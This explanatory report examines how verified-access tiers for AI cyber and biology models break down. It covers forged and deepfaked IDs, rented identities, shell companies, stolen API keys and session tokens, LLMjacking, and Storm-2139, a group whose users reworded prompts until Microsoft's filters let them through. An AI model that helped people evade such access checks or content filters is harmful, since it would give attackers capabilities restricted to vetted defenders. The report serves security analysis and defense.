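# How verified-access tiers for AI models break down in practice

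## What is a verified-access tier, and what does it unlock?

A verified-access tier is a level of access to an AI model with relaxed safeguards, open only to users or organizations that the provider has checked and approved. The safeguards are the model's training to refuse certain requests and separate filters that block or flag requests. The specific relaxation an approved user receives is called an exemption. AI companies use these tiers mainly for cybersecurity. In December 2026, the two main programs were Daybreak, run by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and the Cyber Verification Program, run by Claude's maker, Anthropic.

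The checks come from banks, which use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, usually from identity documents or business records. AI companies also ask about the applicant's work, because a passport does not show whether someone has a good reason to ask a model for attack code.

### One request, two kinds of sender

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the results. These testers need much of what a criminal needs, including a list of weak points and, for some of them, an exploit, which is working code that turns a software flaw into a break-in. As a result, Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, the restrictions on general-purpose models also block legitimate security work. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many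 defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. The user could be a vaccine researcher or someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A filter that checks only the text has to treat them alike, so it either blocks the researcher or helps the attacker. Attackers can also get past such a filter by splitting a plainly harmful request into several harmless-looking ones. Letting users explain their purpose helps little, because anyone can type a cover story. Wybitul proposes using evidence from outside the conversation that is harder to fake, such as an identity document, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

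A provider that relies on identity has less to decide about each request, but it has to be right about the person it approves and about whether that same person is still using the account months later.

### Proposals in 2025, programs in 2026

The idea is about a year older than the current programs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, lists it among several defenses against misuse. Models with dangerous capabilities would be restricted to vetted groups of users and vetted uses, so that attackers have fewer ways to reach those capabilities.

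*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) developed the idea further for cybersecurity, with a sample scheme of three levels. Makers of major operating systems and security products would get a model with minimal safeguards, which could automate even clearly malicious operations. Other trusted defenders would get reduced safeguards, and everyone else would get the ordinary ones. The paper put the big vendors on top partly because well-secured companies are less likely to have their credentials stolen (a credential is anything that proves to a system that a request comes from an approved account). But it also described those companies as high-value targets for nation states, so theft was already a concern when the scheme was proposed.

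Wybitul's own design checks access request by request. The provider sorts sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, a classifier detects when an answer falls into one of them, and the system checks whether the user has the right clearance. An ordinary identity check, at under $2 per user, would be enough for moderate risks, while high risks would require professional certificates. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version, with verification for every question about pathogens, would add friction to only 0.85% of queries. The safety argument is weaker, because Wybitul claims without testing it that providers can make verification strict enough to deter "the overwhelming majority of adversaries". The claim also covers only people who apply for access, since someone who steals or rents a verified account never faces the check.

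OpenAI put its first cyber-specific model behind an application process in April 2026, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). By June the program had three levels, which OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists as the default model, the same model with adjusted safeguards for verified defenders, and a purpose-built cyber model with stronger verification. OpenAI introduced the current names, Blue and Red, on August 10 in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Anthropic's program had a single level of access until October 6, when it switched to three.

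### Who gets in, and on what evidence

In the table, red teaming means playing the attacker against an organization that has agreed to it.

| Level | Who may apply | Work it is for | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organizations | Defense: malware analysis, incident response, code review, sorting of reported flaws | Identity; for organizations, their security capabilities and intended use |
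| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organizations | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Separate approval with stronger verification |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organizations | Defense, much as for Blue | Photo ID; business registration for organizations; a description of the work |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | The same, plus proof of an established security program or testing record |
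| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organizations | Testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |

According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, what the Blue and Red tiers unlock depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on several general-purpose models, but the newest ones, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. Red also reduces refusals on the newest models and adds models that OpenAI trains for cyber work. GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, requires separate approval even for Red users. Riley reported that OpenAI rates that model Critical, the top cybersecurity level in its internal risk framework. According to Shao, researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers,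 and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about the evidence it wants from applicants. Its reviewers may ask about an organization's security capabilities, its planned work and the workspace it will use. They consider identity, risk, the use case and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. A large contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals must be adults on a paid plan with a physical security key, and they can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says some individuals hold Red as an exception. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the exemption for particular users or projects.

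Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, goes into much more detail. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a physical government photo ID, with no photocopies, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access the requirements depend on the applicant:

- An established security firm needs one item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws.
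- A smaller firm with nothing of that kind needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognized certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year.
- An in-house team documents its employer's security program, names its leader, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and adds certificates or examples of its work.

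Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team Access decisions slower. Specialized Access has no target time, because Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. An applicant who fails can reapply after seven days.

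This paperwork, when genuine, establishes that an organization exists and does the kind of work it describes. It establishes less about the individual user. One administrator applies for the organization and can later add colleagues without a new application. On Anthropic's two upper tiers, those colleagues must belong to the team named in the application, the number of seats is capped, and the organization attests that it has run background checks. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user. The provider therefore knows the organization fairly well but relies on it to vouch for most of the people who get access.

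### What stays forbidden

No tier lifts every restriction. In all three of its tiers, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. Its exemptions cover only cybersecurity, so the biology safeguards stay on even for Specialized users. OpenAI has a more general rule that users may not compromise a system with malicious intent, without authorization, or beyond their authorization.

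Both companies also restrict use of the models on behalf of others. OpenAI forbids approved users from reselling Daybreak, sharing it with third parties or building it into a product for customers, and directs firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner program. Axios names Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the companies that may use the models in their products and client work. By default, Anthropic approves organizations only for work on their own systems. A firm that serves clients needs further approval for each service, and its clients may receive finished deliverables but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic may remove a firm that serves customers without that approval.

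Many of these rules depend on users being honest. A filter may well catch a request for something that destroys data on a mass scale, but it cannot verify from a prompt that a server's owner agreed to have it tested, because that agreement is in a separate contract.

### How large the exemption is

In its August announcement, OpenAI reported results from an internal test it calls the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which measures how often models respond to advanced cyber requests. These requests included getting past a login, gaining higher privileges on a machine, and chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model behind Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

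The gap between 1.5% and 2.0% is small because Blue access removes only one of the two layers of safeguards, the filters that screen cyber requests. Sol still has the refusals from its training, and those cover nearly everything in this test. Red access provides a different model, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI illustrates this with a request for a program that gets past the Mac's password store and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. Sol refused it with and without Blue access, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused it too, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

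The test measures little of what Blue unlocks, because it consists of the sort of request that OpenAI reserves for Red and leaves out the malware analysis and incident response that Blue exists for. OpenAI also chose the requests itself and did not say in the announcement how many there were. A different list could give different percentages, but the gap between the two tiers is 93 points, so some of it would probably remain.

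The rate measures how often a model complies, and a model can comply with a request but do it badly. OpenAI's other tests in the same announcement measured skill, with mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits. It was worse at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder task, writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol with Blue access did better within the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when the limit was doubled. The two models are therefore roughly similar in ability, but one of them was about 47 times as likely to comply with the advanced requests.

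Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only approved users can, are one model with different levels of safeguards. Riley reported that Irregular, an AI security lab, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, except on long multistep tasks, where the cyber model was stronger. An outsider who uses someone else's approved account therefore mostly gains permission to use abilities that the public model already has behind its safeguards.

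### Google and biology

Google has a comparable program for cybersecurity called Fairwind. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* introduced it in September 2026 for a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, and only organizations take part. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each applicant's security history and ethical record, and a ban on sharing or selling access. By November, according to Shao, Google was offering vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails.

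Biology has verified-access tiers as well. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. It had enrolled its first participants by September 2026, and Anthropic planned to open it more widely. OpenAI has two routes, both for organizations. One gives vetted institutions broader use of its general models for biology. The other gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialized life-sciences model that began in April 2026 as a preview for US enterprises. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that it opened to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11. Applicants for the preview needed a legitimate research purpose with clear public benefit, controls against abuse, and a secure environment that only approved users could access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life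 sciences research*. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require customers to report any suspected unauthorized access within 24 hours, so OpenAI evidently expects some.

### The chain from applicant to recipient

Suppose a tester at a small security firm gets Red Team Access and uses it to write a report for the firm's own engineers. Several steps must all go right for the exemption to stay where Anthropic granted it. A real person must apply truthfully. The approval attaches to an account, the tester opens the account with a credential, and the login starts a session. In that session the model produces an output (an explanation, some code, a report), which goes to a recipient. A failure at any one step is enough to cause a leak, which is any event that gives an unapproved person the use of the exemption or of what it produced.

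An applicant can invent an identity or use a real person's documents. Even a correctly identified applicant can lie about an employer, a client or a purpose. Photo ID helps detect an invented identity but not a false claim about a job, so Anthropic also wants registries and certificates.

Credentials include passwords, passkeys and API keys. An API key is a secret string that lets software use a model on an account's behalf. After login, the system issues a session token, a temporary secret that keeps the user signed in. A thief who copies the token may not need the password. In an account takeover, someone uses a stolen credential or session to access an approved account. Thieves also take over ordinary AI accounts, and most published figures are about those. Ordinary accounts have their safeguards on, so these figures are good evidence that thieves get accounts but much weaker evidence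 that they get exemptions from safeguards.

Outsiders can get access without stealing it, because an approved user can lend a login to a friend or pass it to a reseller. Resellers sell outsiders the use of accounts they hold, often by routing many customers' requests through those accounts. A hardware-backed passkey, a login secret that never leaves a physical device, is a strong defense against phishing but a weak one against an owner who logs in and then lets someone else use the account.

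The output can still be misused or reach the wrong person when every earlier step has worked. An employee of a vetted firm, using a real name and a valid key, can ask for an exploit that has nothing to do with the firm's business. A tester doing legitimate work can also send the finished code to someone outside the firm. Regulators of guns and medicines call it diversion when something obtained lawfully under an identity check then passes to someone who was not entitled to it. Unlike a person who hands over a rifle, a person who sends code still has it and can send it again.

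The provider controls some of these links better than others. It can check documents at the start, and it can monitor what an account does if it keeps the prompts and outputs (data retention). It can also withdraw a credential, an account or an approval (revocation). Anthropic reserves the right to do this at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. None of these measures can retrieve a file that is already on the recipient's computer.

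## Can a false or borrowed identity pass the check?

Criminals have passed remote identity checks at banks and been hired under other people's names, and verified-access tiers rely on similar checks. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona Identities, a company that verifies people for many online services. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI's process includes a government ID, KYC checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Anthropic asks for a physical ID and sometimes a live selfie.

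Most of the evidence on how well identity checks work comes from banks, employers and laboratory tests. It shows which steps are weak, but not what share of approved AI users misrepresent their identity.

### What each step establishes

Remote checks generally combine some or all of these steps:

| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Document image | The picture looks like a valid government ID | Whether a government issued it, and whether the sender is its owner |
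| Live selfie | A real face was probably in front of the camera | Whose face it was |
| Face match | The selfie resembles the photo on the document | Whether the document is genuine |
| Database lookup | Someone with that name, birth date or ID number exists | Whether the applicant is that person |
| Business registration | A company with that name and number is on an official register | Whether it does any work, who controls it, and whether the applicant may act for it |

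One step can catch some of the fraud that another misses. A face match won't detect a forged document that carries the applicant's own photo. A database lookup can catch that forgery if the name is invented, but not if the forger used a real person's details.

No step in the check tests intent, so someone who has a valid passport and plans to break into a hospital's network passes honestly. But the check can attach a name to the account, so that the provider can ban the person and the police know whom to look for. That should deter some people who have a reputation or a job to lose. It matters much less to someone in a country that won't extradite them, and not at all to someone using another person's name.

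### Forged documents

FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, warned banks in November 2024 about identity documents made with generative AI. Banks had been filing more reports of suspected deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio) since 2023. In some cases, criminals had altered or generated pictures of driver's licenses and passports and combined them with stolen or invented personal details. Some opened accounts using these documents and laundered money from other frauds through the accounts.

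Banks often found the fakes by rechecking account-opening documents that had passed the first time. They found others after noticing unusual account activity. The alert draws on reports of suspicious activity, so it leaves out forgeries that nobody noticed, and it gives no rate. A bank that finds a forgery late may still be able to freeze the money. An AI company that finds one late can close the account, but the forger keeps whatever the model has already written.

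Yurii Nazarenko, who ran a website called OnlyFake, pleaded guilty in February 2026 to a fraud conspiracy and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, customers used the site to generate at least 10,000 fake documents between about 2021 and 2024. They could choose a driver's license from any US state or a passport from the US or about 56 other countries, and they could buy packages of up to 1,000 documents. They could also make the result look like a scan or like a photograph of a card lying on a table.

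That last option was useful because many services want a photograph. Reporters at 404 Media used the site to make an image of a California license that seemed to be lying on a carpet. They used another of its fakes to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, though one success at one company shows only that the method could work.

Anthropic's rules exclude this kind of picture. Besides photocopies, the company rejects screenshots, scans and photos of photos, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Enforcing the rule depends on software that can tell a photographed card from a manufactured image of one. The best recent test of such software was part of the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran at a Maryland laboratory in 2025. In that part, seven document-checking systems examined a mix of genuine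 and fraudulent IDs. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that several performed very poorly and none was robust. Only one system met the target for not accepting fakes, and it missed the target for not rejecting genuine documents, which a different system met.

DHS published those results without naming the products, so they can't be used to judge Persona specifically. But they are a reason not to assume that a commercial document check works just because companies pay for it. A provider can also have a person review doubtful documents or check official records, and a test of the software alone doesn't measure how much those steps would help.

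Banks may soon rely less on judging pictures of IDs. *FinCEN digital credential guidance leaves banks responsible for identity assurance* (McConvey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 FinCEN allowed banks to use government-issued digital credentials for identity checks. A digital driver's license typically carries a cryptographic signature from the issuing agency, which software can verify without judging whether a hologram looks right. Anthropic doesn't accept digital or mobile IDs. Accepting them would make forgery harder but wouldn't stop people from lending out genuine IDs.

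### Synthetic and altered faces

The selfie is meant to stop people from using someone else's document. An impostor has to get past two software checks, one that compares the selfie with the document photo and one that looks for signs that the face isn't live.

DHS tested the comparison step with 1,632 volunteers and 16 systems, all on consumer smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met every minimum threshold and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some of the weaker systems had trouble with the early step of cropping the face from the picture of the ID.

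Spoof detection varied even more. Active systems ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive systems only analyze the image. DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems in 2025. The best, an active system, let no attack through, but results differed widely across the field, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. In an earlier DHS round, Biometric Update reported, four systems stopped every attack, while the worst missed 88% of attacks that used a screen or a printout. The median system missed 2%. Error rates also depended heavily on the model of phone.

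An attacker may get more than one try at a check with a 2% miss rate. Ten independent tries would give about an 18% chance of at least one success. Real tries aren't independent, because a fake that fails once will probably fail again for the same reason. Repeated failures are also a warning sign. Anthropic allows several attempts within one check because most failures come from things like bad lighting. The number of attempts it allows therefore affects security as well as convenience.

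A bigger problem with using these figures for deepfakes is that the tests cover only presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photo, a screen or a mask up to the camera. The US standards agency NIST tested 82 passive algorithms against the same kind of attack in 2023. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reported that the best of them could catch most spoofs, and that combining several helped. But a deepfake doesn't have to appear in front of a camera. FinCEN warned that some applicants replace the live picture with video made in advance, and a system can catch every printout and still fail to detect that substitution.

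FinCEN still recommended live checks, because a synthetic face may show flaws when it has to respond. It told banks to be suspicious of applicants who report repeated technical glitches or ask to switch to another means of communication. By June 2026, India's Ministry of Home Affairs was less confident. It warned that deepfakes could get past face recognition, liveness checks and the video interviews that Indian banks use for KYC, according to the news agency IANS in *AI Deepfakes Threaten Financial Systems* (2026). Criminals were collecting people's facial data through deceptive video calls and using it to impersonate them. Such an impersonator also passes a database lookup, because the person on file exists. *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that the ministry urged banks and financial technology companies to strengthen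 their checks immediately.

Neither warning gives a success rate, but both suggest that a provider shouldn't rely heavily on the selfie. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, made a similar point in a December 2025 report on deepfakes. According to Patomak's *Combatting AI-Enabled Fraud*, the report's suggested defenses include confirming a customer's identity with information from independent sources.

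A genuine document can also carry an altered photo, such as a morph, which blends two people's faces so that it resembles both. If a passport office accepts a morph, it issues a real passport that both people may be able to use to pass the face match. NIST runs ongoing tests of morph-detection software, and its *FATE MORPH* page shows an updated report from January 2026. Morphs are easiest to stop at the passport office, which an AI company doesn't control.

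### Borrowed and rented identities

A person can pass the check with their own face and a genuine document, then hand the account to somebody else for a fee. Better spoof detection doesn't help here because nothing has been faked. Banks have the same problem with money mules, who open accounts in their own names for criminals to use.

A rented identity is harder for the provider to detect than a stolen one because its owner cooperates. The owner won't complain, as a theft victim might, and can take a new selfie whenever the provider asks, which a thief would need a deepfake to do. Repeating the identity check every month would therefore catch some thieves but hardly any renters. The provider can detect renters, if at all, by how they use the account after the check.

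The best-documented cases of borrowed identities come from hiring. North Korean IT workers have taken remote jobs at American companies under other people's names, often with the help of "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the US keeps company laptops running so the worker appears to be local. Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv pleaded guilty in November 2025 to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft for his part in a years-long scheme in which North Korean workers used identities stolen from US citizens to get jobs at 40 US companies. The court sentenced him to 60 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

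In this case, 40 companies hired people who were using stolen names, even though an employer usually sees far more of a new hire than an AI company sees of an applicant. A one-time check with a phone is therefore unlikely to be much harder for someone equally determined to fool. However, employers don't specialize in checking identities, and we can't tell from the case how many others turned these applicants away.

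A North Korean worker hired onto a vetted company's security team under a stolen name might not have to go through Persona at all, because the company's own administrator could give them a seat. The background checks that Anthropic expects of organizations in its upper tiers may not help, since a check on a stolen name examines the victim's record, which is clean.

### Real companies with nothing behind them

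A business registration number is easy to verify, but a company can have one without having staff, customers or an office. Many of these shell companies have lawful uses, but they are also a standard tool of financial crime. In an advisory on payroll tax fraud, the U.S. Department of the Treasury described a labor broker setting up a shell company and opening a bank account for it, sometimes with a foreign passport. The passport and the company registration can both be real even though the business is fake. Financial institutions reported over $2.5 billion in suspicious activity connected with these payroll schemes in 2025.

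In a field experiment reported in *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how hard it is to set up a company without identifying yourself. They posed as consultants who wanted to set one up confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Under international standards, somebody involved in forming a company should establish who the real owner is. The researchers recorded whether each firm replied and what identification it demanded, counting a certified copy of an identity document as proper identification.

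In 48% of the replies, the firm did not demand proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity document. These figures exclude the many firms that never answered, so they don't show what share of all such firms would sell an anonymous company. But the rate among replies is what matters to a buyer. If each reply had an independent 48% chance of being lax, three replies would give about an 86% chance of finding at least one lax firm.

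The researchers also varied the emails at random to see what changed the firms' behavior:

- Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some of those mentioned penalties as well. Neither made firms more likely to ask for identification.
- Some offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Firms that received this offer demanded certified documents much less often.
- Some came from customers whose profile suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Firms were warier of the apparent terrorists, but on the whole they were surprisingly insensitive to obvious signs of crime.

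Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. This evidence suggests that a reviewer has more reason to question a Delaware company than one from the Cayman Islands.

The experiment is more than a decade old, and several countries have changed their rules since, so the percentages may not hold today. The firms were also selling companies by email and had little to lose from a bad customer, whereas an AI company risks a public scandal. Still, an AI company that accepts a registration number is relying on whoever formed the customer's company to have known who owned it, and the experiment gives good reason not to rely on that.

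Anthropic asks for more than a number, at least in its upper tiers, but a shell company could still plausibly get through the paperwork for Defense Access. Red Team Access requires a small firm to have been registered for at least a year. This excludes newly formed companies, but an applicant could wait out the year or buy an idle company that is old enough. The redactions Anthropic allows in a contract or test report protect the client, but they can also remove the details a reviewer would need to check that the client exists.

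The requirement for two testers with recognized certificates is probably the hardest for a shell company to meet, because Anthropic can check a certificate with the body that issued it. But the certificate's owner might have lent the company their name, so the reviewer would want to hear from the tester directly.

### When Anthropic could not check nationality

An identity check can also work as designed and still not establish a fact that later matters, as Anthropic found with nationality in June 2026. On June 9, it released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees too, according to the company's *Statement on the US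 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* pointed out that driver's licenses in most US states don't show citizenship, and that foreigners living in the US on a visa can get them. A user could therefore have passed an identity check with a license and Anthropic still couldn't have told whether the order applied to them.

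Anthropic was already introducing ID checks for some users at the time, which led to speculation that it meant to use them to enforce the ban. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at the company, denied any connection and said the checks applied to only a small subset of users.

The shutdown of Mythos 5 is the more informative one for verified access, because Anthropic had chosen those partners itself. Knowing that a partner was a reputable company evidently didn't allow Anthropic to establish its employees' citizenship within hours. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

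## How are approved accounts, keys and sessions stolen?

The provider checks a user's identity before the first prompt. After that, its servers treat any request with a valid credential as the approved user's, whoever sent it. For this reason, Biometric Update describes OpenAI's process as two separate controls: identity proofing connects a real person to an account, and a login credential protects that account afterwards.

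Most documented thefts involve ordinary AI or cloud accounts, so they show how thieves get credentials more clearly than how often those credentials carry an exemption.

### Passwords, keys and tokens

A second login factor is something the user needs besides the password, such as a code from a phone. How much it helps depends on the credential:

| Credential | Usual exposure | How long it works | Does a second factor protect it? |
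|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Fake login pages, malware, reuse on a site that hackers later breach | Until the owner changes it | Yes, at login |
| API key | Published code, unprotected configuration files | Until it expires or someone revokes it | No |
| Cloud credential, which controls a company's rented computing services | Published code, break-ins to the company's servers | Hours to years, depending on the type | Often for a person's login, rarely for a program's |
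| Session token | Malware, fake login pages that relay the real one | Minutes to months, sometimes longer | No, because the user has already passed it |

API keys let programs work unattended, so using one can't depend on someone typing in a code from a phone. Cloud credentials are potentially worse to lose, because some let a thief create more credentials or switch on services the company has never used.

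Session tokens are the hardest case for a verified-access tier because a thief can take one even after a secure login. Okta's *Defending against Session Hijacking* lists the two most common methods as malware on the user's device and a phishing site that relays traffic between the user and the real site. In the phishing attack, the user completes a real login, including the second factor, and the phishing site keeps the token.

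### LLMjacking

Running a large language model (LLM) is expensive, so stolen access to one is worth money even to someone with no interest in attack code. Sysdig, a cloud security company, named this kind of theft LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who broke into a server running outdated web software, stole cloud credentials from it, and used them to try to run Anthropic's Claude. The intruders also had a script that tested credentials against ten AI services. Brucato concluded that they meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid for the usage.

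Brucato estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day in the worst case, if a thief used Claude 2 up to the usage limit in four cloud regions around the clock. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (September 2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day because newer models cost more. Sysdig also recorded more than 85,000 requests by thieves, 61,000 of them within three hours on July 11. About 95% of the prompts it analyzed were role-play, much of it sexual. One user, apparently a student in Russia, where sanctions restrict access to these services, wanted help with a university project about chatbots.

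According to the same two Sysdig posts, cloud companies left AI models off by default, and customers had to request access, sometimes with a short form. Brucato called this a speed bump. By September, Sysdig was seeing thieves try to turn the models on from victims' accounts, sometimes successfully. An application for a verified-access tier is a far bigger obstacle than that form. But once the provider has approved an organization, the organization's administrators decide who gets the exemption, so an administrator's stolen login is probably worth more than a tester's.

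By 2026, victims were reporting actual charges on the scale of Sysdig's estimates. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes break-ins that its Mandiant division investigated at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and that some organizations had accumulated $1 million before anyone revoked the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case in which thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. In another case, a service sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim company with almost $1 million in costs. Several victims had never activated the AI services that the thieves used.

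Companies call in Mandiant after serious incidents, so the losses in its cases are not typical. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who opened a bill in April and found $25,000 of unauthorized use.

### Storm-2139

In July 2024, Microsoft discovered what is now the best-documented theft from an AI service with restricted access. Phillip Misner, who leads the company's AI incident response team, noticed that someone was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualized images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, according to Microsoft's May 2025 account.

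The keys belonged to customers of Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes it as a "Limited Access" service, open only to customers who meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria. Microsoft could also grant trusted customers something much like an exemption, by approving them for full control of the content filters and letting some switch off its abuse monitoring.

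Microsoft alleges that the group it calls Storm-2139 stole keys from multiple customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. In its February 2025 complaint, Microsoft conceded that it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. In the May account, Microsoft said customers had left them exposed on a public platform.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users. A user typed a prompt into a simple program, and a relay server attached a stolen key, forwarded the request to Azure and sent back the picture. The user needed neither a key nor programming skill. Some of the relays also handled other companies' AI services. Brucato had seen relay software of the same name two months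 before Misner's discovery.

It's less clear that anyone in the group got an exemption from the filters. According to Microsoft, the filters kept rejecting prompts, and users reworded them until some got through. With a key whose owner had turned the filters down, they would presumably have had much less need to do that. The stolen keys apparently got outsiders past Microsoft's approval of customers but not past the ordinary safeguards, which they evaded by other means.

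Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other laws. The court issued a restraining order and an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Masada announced the case in January in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, after the court unsealed it. Members of the group speculated online about who the defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One email described a relay with over 3,500 users, a number Microsoft published without confirming.

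These tips helped Microsoft name four defendants on February 27, 2025, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified one person in Illinois and another in Florida. It withheld their names and dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. By May, it alleged that six people had built the tools, that another ten had used them, and that the network had made thousands of abusive images. It was also referring other people to the police in several countries. At least three of the alleged users did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules.

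Google found the same business of relays and stolen keys in its 2026 investigations, so the lawsuit evidently didn't deter the wider trade, though Microsoft called it a powerful deterrent to the group's members.

### Keys left in public

Storm-2139 had many keys to choose from because developers often paste a key into a program while testing it, then publish the code with the key still inside. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, also sent 2.5 million email alerts to people who had just published secrets of any kind.

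According to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), GitGuardian's count of secrets for the previous year is much larger than the number of keys a thief could have used. The count depends on what the company's software can detect, what the company defines as a secret and how it treats duplicates, and finding a key doesn't establish that it worked or that anyone exploited it.

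*Keys on Doormats* (2026) avoids part of that problem by counting only valid keys. The researchers analyzed 10 million popular websites and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services, exposed for 12 months on average. About half of the keys disappeared from the sites within two weeks after the researchers began notifying the people responsible, which suggests that many owners hadn't known the keys were exposed. The study covers websites, whereas GitGuardian's alerts concern published code. Because the 14 services are popular ones in general, the study is better evidence of how long an exposed key can remain useful than of how many AI keys are exposed.

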